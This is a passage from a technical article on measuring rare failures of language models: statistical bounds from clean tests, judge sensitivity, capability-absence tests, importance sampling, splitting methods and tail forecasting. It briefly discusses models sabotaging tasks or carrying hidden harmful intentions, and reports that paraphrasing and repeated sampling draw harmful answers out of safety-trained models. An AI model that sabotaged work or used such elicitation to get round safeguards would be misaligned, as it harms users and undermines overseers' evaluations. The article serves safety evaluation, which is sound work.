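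If a judge misses half of the failures, it detects them at a rate of only p/2 in a model with failure rate p. The upper bound on p therefore doubles to about 6/n, or 0.2% after 3,000 trials with no detected failures. More generally, the bound is about 3/(n × sensitivity), where sensitivity is the fraction of failures the judge detects.

The evaluator also has to know the judge's sensitivity. If she tried the judge on ten known failures and it caught five, its true sensitivity could be as low as 19%. Allowing for both sources of uncertainty raises the bound to about 0.66%, at an overall confidence of 95%. This still assumes that the ten known failures resemble the ones she is looking for. If the judge cannot recognise some kind of failure, a clean result puts no bound on how often that kind occurs.

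A report of zero failures often hides this problem. A judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 30 of 3,000 acceptable transcripts. Experts would read and dismiss those 30, and the evaluator would report no failures even though no expert had read the other 2,970.

### What a clean record predicts

The evaluator may also want to know how likely the model is to stay clean, which requires a prior. If she initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the average probability of n clean trials is 1/(n + 1), and of n + m clean trials 1/(n + m + 1). After n clean trials, the probability that the next m are also clean is the ratio of the two,

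(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this probability is about one half. After 3,000 clean trials, the next 3,000 have only an even chance of all being clean, and the next million have a 0.3% chance.

With so little information in the data, the prior can determine the answer. Here are three evaluators who have seen the same 3,000 clean trials:

| Belief before testing | Next 3,000 clean | Next million clean |
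|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 50% | 0.3% |
| 50% chance of a perfect model, otherwise a rate of 1 in 10,000 | 89% | 57% |
| 50% chance of a perfect model, otherwise every rate equally likely | 99.98% | 99.97% |

The third evaluator is nearly certain because of what she assumed about imperfect models. She treated all their possible failure rates as equally likely, which gave a 99.9% probability to rates above 0.1%. Failures at those rates would probably have appeared in 3,000 trials. She gave very little probability to a rate as low as one failure in 10,000 uses, so she still considered it unlikely after the test.

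### The argument from reliability engineering

Engineers faced this problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the even-odds result for continuous operation. After any period without a failure, an observer who started with no relevant beliefs should expect an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Such an observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

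They also worked out what someone would have to believe beforehand to need less testing. In one of their examples, software runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million. To conclude this, she must have thought before the test that the chance was already 46%, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails once every 10 billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the process enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from an experiment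 in which researchers removed one program's bugs in turn. They estimated that the program would have met the requirement after 23 fixes, but that finding the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with confidence C that a car has a probability of at least R of completing each mile without a death, it must drive

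n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

miles without one. With C at 95% and the human death rate as the limit, n is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Part of this argument does not apply to language models, because a conversation takes seconds and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that engineers could establish extreme reliability for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. They added that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The main doubt was therefore now about the test set-up and the mechanism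 that decides whether each result is correct. For a language model, that mechanism is usually a judge, and running more trials does not make the judge more reliable.

### Letting other evidence supply the prior

All these calculations assume almost no prior knowledge of the system's safety. *Driving to Safety*, for example, considers only the miles that a car has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a researcher who re-analysed Kalra and Paddock's problem, argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions. Evidence about those precautions can justify some confidence in the car's safety before it drives its first mile, so testing only has to add to that confidence.

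Littlewood and Strigini had considered this reply in 1993 and thought it helped only a little. One source of prior confidence is the developer's record. If an observer starts with no view of the developer's method, and n earlier products made that way all met the requirement, the probability that the next one also meets it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90% confidence. But the developer has to know that all eight met the requirement, which may take years of use, and that the new product is similar enough to them. Littlewood and Strigini object to unsupported priors, and they later denied having set any fixed limit on what engineers can establish.

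Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use partial prior knowledge without inventing the rest. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor only for a statement that she can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at or below some goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the lowest final confidence in the claim. If testing finds no failures, this worst-case prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the limit that she wants to rule out. With prior confidence θ in a goal ε and a limit L, her confidence after n clean trials is

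θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n].

Suppose the evaluator's limit is a failure rate of 0.1% and the goal is 0.01%. If she starts with 90% confidence that the model meets the goal, she needs about 830 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that it is within the limit. If she starts with 50%, she needs about 3,270, and with 10%, about 5,710. The exact version of the rule of three requires 2,995. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

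With this method, no number of failure-free trials can support a claim that the failure rate is below the goal, because the worst-case prior assigns no probability to such rates. A single failure also greatly increases the testing required. To claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the conservative method with 90% prior confidence requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a uniform prior. Once a death has occurred, the worst-case prior puts that 90% on a rate so low that even one death would have been almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence against that rate.

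Updates to the system create a further difficulty, especially for language models, which developers revise often. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles before its maker releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. If she is 99% confident, it needs 19 million more miles, and if she is 80% confident, it needs 170 million. The 170 million miles are more than the first version needed, because she had strong independent grounds for confidence in that version, while her confidence in the new one rests only on a comparison with it.

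The worst-case prior for one claim, such as "the rate is below 0.1%", may be too optimistic for another, such as an estimate of the average rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a related problem with logs that record that a safety monitor failed, but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. Even assessors who try to use such logs conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

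It is hard to say what would justify 90% prior confidence that a language model's failure rate is very low. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes how Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The company had planned to argue separately that the model was unable to commit catastrophic sabotage, did not intend to, and would be caught if it tried. The first argument had become doubtful, and the third needed monitoring that no developer fully had. Bowman was fairly convinced that the model had no hidden harmful intentions, but could not rule out rare failures in which something in the context changed its behaviour. The final report combined dozens of smaller claims and judged the risk very low. He calls it a risk report because "safety case" implies a rigour that the field has not reached. Such an argument may be sound,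 but deriving a figure for θ from it would take further judgement.

### Testing whether a capability is absent

Developers often report that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as carrying out a particular cyberattack. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats this as a one-sided test against a threshold. The evaluator assumes that the model succeeds at least at the threshold rate, and rejects that assumption only if she sees so few successes that the result would be unlikely at that rate. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of error, she needs 299 trials without a success, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%.

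They applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, if a model never succeeds in 50 trials, the upper bound on its success rate is still 5.8%, so no result from an evaluation of that size could support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

An evaluation also needs a reasonable chance of clearing a model that really is below the threshold. A power curve shows this chance for each true success rate. These are points on the curves for three tests with a 1% threshold, which differ in how many successes they allow:

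| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 773 | 3 | 46% | 99% |

The shortest test fails a quarter of models that are ten times better than the threshold. The evaluator therefore has to choose in advance how many trials to run and how many successes to allow. If she runs 299 trials, sees one success and then extends the test to 473, her risk of passing a model at the threshold exceeds 5%.

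A sequential test lets the evaluator check after every trial without this problem. The sequential probability ratio test compares two rates, for example the 1% threshold and a much safer 0.1%. Each trial without a success multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. The evaluator stops when the ratio is high enough to pass the model or low enough to fail it. With about a 5% risk of passing a model at the threshold and a 10% risk of failing one at 0.1%, she can stop and pass the model after 320 trials without a success. One success would add about 254 trials.

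Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. That saving must be relative to larger tests, such as the one with 473 trials, because no test with a 5% risk of error can pass a model after fewer than 299 trials without a success. A model at the threshold would produce such a run more than 5% of the time. Stopping early can reduce the number of trials, but the rule of three still sets the minimum needed to pass a model.

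They also provide corrections for testing many capabilities at once. With ten capabilities, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of clean trials needed for a 1% threshold from 299 to 528. The Simes procedure, which is less strict, sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%.

Whether a developer should correct for multiple tests depends on the decision. If it publishes ten separate claims, it should correct for their number. If it will release the model only if the model passes all ten tests, it doesn't need a correction, because a model that exceeds even one threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. In studies that look for evidence of harm, such as trials of whether a model helps novices, a correction makes harm harder to detect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that strict corrections can hide real risks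 in such studies and recommends reporting results with and without them.

### What the model did not do and what it cannot do

Even a statistically sound finding of zero failures applies only to the people and methods involved in the test. Suppose a model can complete an attack in 40% of attempts when it has good tools and instructions, but in only 0.1% when an evaluator simply asks. An evaluator who makes 100 plain requests has a 90% chance of seeing no successful attacks. Ten attempts with good tools and instructions would all fail only 0.6% of the time, so ten such failures would be far stronger evidence that a model can't complete the attack.

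Kaur therefore judges a method by how differently it performs against dangerous and acceptable models. If a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign lowers the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If dangerous models failed on 0.1% of ordinary test prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. If the attackers would succeed against 90% of both kinds of model, an unsuccessful campaign would not help distinguish them. These rates are illustrative, and in practice an evaluator rarely has enough models known to be dangerous to measure such rates.

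Published evaluations are often criticized for weak methods. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a forum post, argues that developers don't try hard enough to bring out their models' abilities and so underestimate them. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) uses a theoretical model to examine the consequences. When the chance of detecting capabilities above a certain severity dropped to 10%, the estimate fell increasingly far below the true capability. So if evaluators have the weakest tests for the most severe capabilities, a result of zero is least trustworthy for those capabilities.

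The relevant number of attempts also differs between accidents and misuse. A success rate of 0.1% per attempt may be tolerable if each user tries once, but an attacker who can make 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing with 3,000 trials and no successes would rule out that rate with only about 95% confidence.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. That is right if the bound has to cover every possible method, including ones nobody has invented. But an evaluator can still bound the success rate of a specified method, and the bound is useful if that method is at least as good as anything a realistic attacker could use. The evaluator needs evidence about attackers to support that comparison, because the trials don't provide any.

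Knowing how a system works is occasionally enough to establish that it cannot do something, without any trials. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose architecture and training data show that it cannot process audio. But nobody can yet tell from a current model's architecture whether it could carry out a cyberattack.

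## Sampling rare failures more often and correcting for it

A test that finds no failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. Estimating the rate requires observing some failures, and when they are rare, that takes a huge number of samples. If each output is a failure with probability p, the relative standard error from n independent outputs is √((1 − p)/(np)). When failures are rare, this is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need about a million outputs. Expert labels at $500 per output would then cost $500 million.

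She can reduce this cost by sampling in a way that produces more failures, then correcting the estimate for the change.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, an evaluator estimates the failure rate of one model, the target model, by drawing outputs from a related model that fails more often, the proposal model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives each a probability. By multiplying the probabilities each model gives to an output's tokens, she can calculate how likely that model was to write the whole output.

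Let h(x) be 1 if output x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The target's failure rate for a given prompt is the sum over all outputs of target(x) × h(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by the proposal's probability leaves the sum unchanged:

failure rate = Σ proposal(x) × [target(x)/proposal(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal, with each failure weighted by the term in square brackets. The evaluator therefore adds up the weights of the failures in her sample and divides by the total number of outputs in the sample. This estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every failure that the target can.

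Suppose a failure has a probability of 0.0001 under the target and 0.2 under the proposal, and every failure has the same weight, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The expected number of failures in 400 outputs from the proposal is 80, which gives an estimate of 80 × 0.0005/400, or 0.0001. The relative standard error is √(0.8/(400 × 0.2)), or 10%. These 400 samples are therefore as precise as a million direct ones, and expert labels for the 400 would cost $200,000.

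Acceptable outputs have a much larger weight here, 0.9999/0.8, or about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flagged one of them, the estimate would rise by 0.3 percentage points, to about 32 times the true rate. Experts should therefore check every flagged output.

In practice, the weights of the failures vary. If the proposal fails with probability π, and the standard deviation of the weights among its failures is c times their mean, the squared relative error is

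[(1 + c²)/π − 1]/n.

Small differences between the models multiply over a long output. Suppose the logarithm of the two models' probability ratio varies independently from token to token, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Estimating the failure rate with a 10% relative error then takes about 3,600 samples instead of 400 if failures are 200 tokens long. If they are 1,000 tokens long, it takes about 11 million, which is more than direct sampling needs. A good proposal model therefore fails often but otherwise writes much as the target does.

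### Failures that the proposal rarely produces

The estimate can also be badly wrong while looking precise. Suppose the target fails in only two ways, openly complying with a harmful request and hiding harmful details in a story, each with a probability of 0.00005. The proposal complies openly 20% of the time but hides harmful details in a story only once in a million outputs.

In 400 samples, the evaluator has a 0.04% chance of seeing a hidden failure. She will almost certainly estimate a rate of about 0.00005, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.00004 to 0.00006, although the true rate is 0.0001. Repeating the experiment will give nearly the same answer. The method is still unbiased because, on the rare occasions when a hidden failure appears, its weight of 50 raises the estimate to over 12%.

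To check for hidden failures, she could draw a moderate number of outputs directly from the target. In 100,000 outputs, she would expect about ten failures, five of them hidden, and could see from the weights of those five that the proposal almost never produces such outputs. The common check that the weights of all outputs, including acceptable ones, average about 1 would not help here, because the missing outputs account for only 0.00005 of the total.

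Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) produced a similar error in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by changing the definition of failure. They used two proposal-based methods to estimate how often a small model writes a very toxic story, and both came within 8% of a reference estimate from direct sampling. When they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same outputs, the new estimates were only about 40% of the new reference, because the proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted. Evaluators who change their definition of harm should therefore draw new samples.

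### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probability of individual requests. They first measured how much a single answer can miss, using 313 harmful requests from a public test set, StrongREJECT, with no added tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Five open models answered each request 10,000 times, and also once "greedily", always choosing the most probable next token. A judge decided which answers were harmful.

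| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. The larger Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B tie on greedy answers. Angell and colleagues report that Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen with few samples per request, but to more requests than Qwen after 1,000 samples.

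The last column describes a very persistent attacker, and models could rank differently for ordinary users. Suppose model X gives a harmful answer to 74% of requests once in every 1,000 attempts, while model Y does so for 10% of requests once in every 20. After 10,000 attempts per request, X looks far worse, scoring 74% to Y's 10%. But a user who makes one random request once gets a harmful answer from X 0.07% of the time and from Y 0.5% of the time. The last column is also sensitive to the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flags 1 refusal in 10,000 would give a perfectly safe model a score of 63%.

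Angell and colleagues then estimated each request's probability of failure from 1,000 outputs of a less safe proposal model and compared the results with estimates from the 10,000 direct samples. Most of the estimates agreed, and the researchers report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. Making the proposal model less safe produced more failures but also made it less similar to the target model, and an intermediate level of safety worked best.

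They also say that 500 samples are enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The evidence for this is weaker, because at that rate the direct sampling used as a reference would produce only one expected failure. It would find none 37% of the time, and the comparison left out requests where that happened. The remaining references would average about 1.6 in 10,000, which is above the true rate. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the reference contains about ten failures, and its 95% interval runs from about half the observed rate to almost twice it.

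Angell and colleagues also tested the method on harmless questions, using 20 per behaviour to estimate how often two models flattered the user or made up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two behaviours.

### How much the wording matters

A precise estimate for one request may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The probability of a harmful answer often varied by several orders of magnitude across wordings of the same request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the paraphrase most likely to elicit one.

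The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high (the winner's curse), but direct sampling confirmed that the effect was real. For each of 100 requests, the check used 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

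An evaluator therefore needs estimates for many wordings. If F is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. If 1% of prompts exceed the level, 100 new ones have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues tested this formula by estimating F from 30% of the paraphrases, and it accurately predicted the results for the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the "new" prompts were rewordings of requests already in the first group. Predictions for requests on unfamiliar subjects could be much worse.

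Their experiments covered single answers from models that do not reason before answering. They give a formula for reasoning models, where the weight covers the reasoning as well as the answer. Reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so the weights could become too uneven to be useful.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure in stages. It needs a severity score that rises as a case gets closer to failure. For rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to the failure level, the failure rate is a chain of conditional probabilities:

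P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(failure given score ≥ the last threshold).

A common version works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 random cases and score them.
2. Set the threshold so that the top 100 pass, and discard the rest.
3. Make small random changes to the survivors to create 900 new cases. Reject any change that takes a case below the threshold, and accept the others at rates that preserve the original distribution above it.
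4. Score the new set, raise the threshold and repeat until enough cases are failures.

A real example comes from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, who call their method RARETRAP. They estimated how often random prompts make the model Qwen3-14B repeat itself almost endlessly. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as fewer of the short word sequences in an answer are distinct, and a score of 0.99 counted as failure. The top tenth of the first set scored at least 0.38, the top tenth of the second at least 0.57, and the top tenth of the third at least 0.65. In the fourth set, 41% reached 0.99. The estimated rate is

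0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.00041,

from 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 answers. Direct sampling would find only one or two failures in that many. If the cases in each set were independent, the relative standard error would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 86,000 answers to match it. The true error is larger because cases that descend from the same survivor tend to be alike.

The number of answers needed rises slowly as failures become rarer. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires another 900 answers, so estimating a rate of one in a billion would take about 8,200.

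Splitting only works well if cases on the way to failure look worse than ordinary ones. If a model misbehaves only when it sees an exact phrase, and behaves perfectly when one word is different, intermediate thresholds can't guide the search towards that phrase. If half of the failures are like this, the estimate will usually settle near half the true rate, as it would with a poor proposal model.

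The score also needs many possible values. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives one of five scores, and if 99% of answers score 0, no threshold separates the top tenth from the rest. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that tied scores can bias their estimates. They measured length and repetition, which a program can score exactly, but measuring deception would require a judge that reliably grades how deceptive an answer is.

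### RARETRAP and the choice of prompts

RARETRAP needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. It converts random numbers into strings of 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a second model, called the surrogate. Changing the random numbers slightly then produces the new prompts that splitting requires.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 answers. The figure of 200, cited in their abstract, applies to behaviours that occur at least 10% of the time. They measured these by direct sampling, without splitting. They used 3,700 answers to estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, produces at least 20,000 tokens in response to about 1 prompt in 3,000.

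The researchers compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, with five runs each. In all four, the average of the runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover.

The results depend heavily on the surrogate. When NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B served as its own surrogate, it produced at least 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of prompts, compared with 0.93% when a small Qwen model was the surrogate. The choice can also affect comparisons between models. A newer Nemotron model and Qwen3.8-27B had similar rates of extreme repetition with one surrogate, 5.7% and 5.0%, but with another, Nemotron's rate was seven times that of Qwen3.8-27B. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as controlled comparisons, not as rates in deployment. An evaluator could still compare successive versions of a model under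 the same surrogate, but a ranking should hold under several surrogates.

### Splitting inside the model

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) applied splitting to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Activations vary continuously, so small changes are easier to make than in text. The rare event was a random input making a particular token the model's top choice for the next token. The severity score was the margin by which that token led or trailed the strongest alternative.

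The method was tested on Wu and Hilton's benchmark of tiny models with one, two or four layers, for which direct sampling with about 4.3 billion inputs had established rates from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Each estimate used 2,000 sets of activations and 900 rounds of small changes at every level. With 40% surviving each level, estimating a rate of 1 in a billion takes about 23 levels. This takes less computation than it might seem because only the last step of the model has to run each time.

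The estimates were often far from the reference. Depending on the model and type of input, the standard deviation of the error across tokens was between 0.7 and 3.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 5 to more than 1,000. Some of the tokens were chosen because the method had done badly on them before. At a probability of one in a billion, the reference has a relative standard error of 48%, which is too small to explain errors of this size.

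Repeated runs on the same token nearly always agreed, typically to within a factor of 1.3. An evaluator who judged accuracy by repeating the procedure would have been far too confident.

The main cause was probably the starting distribution. Parulekar and Liu draw activations from a statistical distribution fitted to about 65,000 real ones, so the estimate applies to that distribution, not to actual prompts. Some of the activations may not correspond to any possible text. For the hardest type of input, they tested how the estimates for only 12 tokens changed as extreme values became more common in the distribution. With a bell curve, where extremes are very rare, the estimates for 11 of the 12 tokens were at least 1,000 times too low. This fell to one token with their usual distribution and to none with a distribution that made extremes still more common.

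An older and much faster method, which recombines parts of observed activations, tended to overestimate instead. It did better than Parulekar and Liu's method when they penalised underestimates heavily, but theirs usually did better when both kinds of error counted about equally. Overestimating is usually the less dangerous mistake in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### Weighted ensembles

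The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues (October 2026) applies a form of splitting while the target model writes its answers. It uses no proposal model. The target model writes many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method groups similar partial answers, copies some in the groups that have few, and removes some from the groups that have many. Each partial answer has a weight, and the copying and removal leave each group's total weight unchanged.

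Suppose there are eight partial answers with a weight of 1/8 each, and one of them has started to turn toxic. The method might make four copies of it, each with a weight of 1/32, and keep four of the other seven at 7/32 each. The weights still add up to 1. Each copy that becomes a failure adds 1/32 to the estimated failure rate. The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the answers, but a bad grouping makes it noisier.

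In the test on toxic stories, each run used 14,336 samples. The reference rate was 1.24 in 100,000, based on 13 failures in 1,048,576 direct samples. The best of the reported groupings used the model's internal representations early in the story and a toxicity score later. Its estimates averaged 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs, about 1% from the reference.

That agreement is partly luck. The standard deviation between runs was 2.07 in 100,000, which is larger than the estimate itself, so even the average of 40 runs is uncertain by about 26%. The reference, with its 13 failures, is uncertain by about 28%. The method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many samples as direct sampling.

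Liu and colleagues also tried Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method on this task. About 45% of the outputs it sampled were failures, but its estimates varied more between runs than estimates from direct sampling would have with the same budget, presumably because the weights were so uneven.

Their other test used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run and a reference from 10,000 direct samples.

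| Type of request | Reference rate | Weighted ensemble estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 26% |

The first two behaviours are common enough that, judging by the reported spread, 1,024 direct samples would have been at least as precise as the method. For illegal goods, the spread was less than half of what direct sampling would give, though this is based on only five runs. Importance sampling had larger errors, of 31%, 44% and 129%. But on the disinformation request, its proposal model produced failures only 2.3% of the time, less often than the target did, so the test is weak evidence of how well importance sampling works with a well-chosen proposal.

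### What each method needs and measures

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What the estimated rate refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Output probabilities from both models, and internal access to build the proposal | Answers to one fixed prompt |
| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | Answers only, and a graded severity score | Synthetic prompts from a chosen surrogate |
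| Activation-space splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | The model's activations and its score for every possible next token | A fitted distribution of activations |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Control over partial answers, a way to score failures and, for the best version, the model's internals | Answers to one fixed prompt |

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model is limited to RARETRAP. A developer can use everything in the table, but still has to convert these rates into the one it wants, usually the share of deployment conversations that go wrong.

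Methods for a fixed prompt help when each prompt seldom produces a failure. They help much less when few prompts can produce one at all. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 makes a model sabotage its task 10% of the time, and the others never do. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If an evaluator draws 100 random prompts from deployment and measures each one's elicitation probability perfectly, she will still find zero for all of them 90% of the time. She would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one that can cause sabotage. If she can only take a limited number of samples, she should therefore start with a rough estimate for many prompts and use the remaining samples on those where failures seem most likely.

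## Extrapolating to failure rates below those observed

The sampling methods in the previous section estimate a rate from the failures they produce. Sometimes an evaluator can't produce any failures, or shouldn't. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

The evaluator can instead measure how close the model comes to failing on the cases she has, and extrapolate the trend to rarer ones. This requires far fewer samples, but it assumes that the trend holds for cases she has never seen.

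### Rare prompts and rare answers

A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because an ordinary prompt leads to it only occasionally. Eshra and colleagues divide recent methods similarly, into those for studying rare outcomes across inputs and those for studying random variation in the answers to a fixed prompt.

The same distinction applies to extrapolation. An evaluator can extend a trend from common prompts to rarer ones, or from answers that are common in a less safe model to answers that her own model hardly ever gives.

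### Forecasting the worst prompt

The formula that Angell and colleagues used for new wordings, 1 − Fⁿ, depends on F, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is at or below some level. If the evaluator estimates F by counting test prompts, she will predict zero chance of a prompt worse than the worst she has tested. To estimate the chance of a worse one, she has to assume something about the shape of the distribution beyond that point.

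Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume that it follows a straight line on a suitable scale. Their method works like this:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each prompt in an evaluation set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value, so extending a line can never give a probability above 1.
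3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all prompts that would score higher than each.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the evaluator finds that 1 prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. For simplicity, she draws the line through these two points. Between them, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Because the line is straight on this scale, −log p falls by another third with every further tenfold step.

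| Prompts at least this bad | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

She can use the same line to forecast how many prompts would produce the behaviour more often than a given rate. Here, about 1 prompt in 2.6 million would produce it more than 10% of the time. She can also estimate the chance of at least one failure when users send many different prompts once each. That chance is about 12% for 100,000 prompts and about 73% for a million. The worst of the 100,000 prompts would probably fail only about 1.7% of the time, but the overall chance is higher because the small risks from many prompts add up.

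The method requires accurate estimates of very small probabilities. Measuring a probability of 1 in a million by sampling would take millions of answers for a single prompt. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. That leaves out every other wording of the same answer, so it understates the chance of a harmful answer. They suggest using importance sampling to measure the chance of any harmful answer with less computation.

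### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, another model wrote prompts to extract 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information, about 100,000 prompts for each. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Jones and colleagues fitted their line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the evaluation prompts. Its forecasts depend mostly on ordinary prompts.

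Forecasts from the line were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecasts. Jones and colleagues report the average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into factors.

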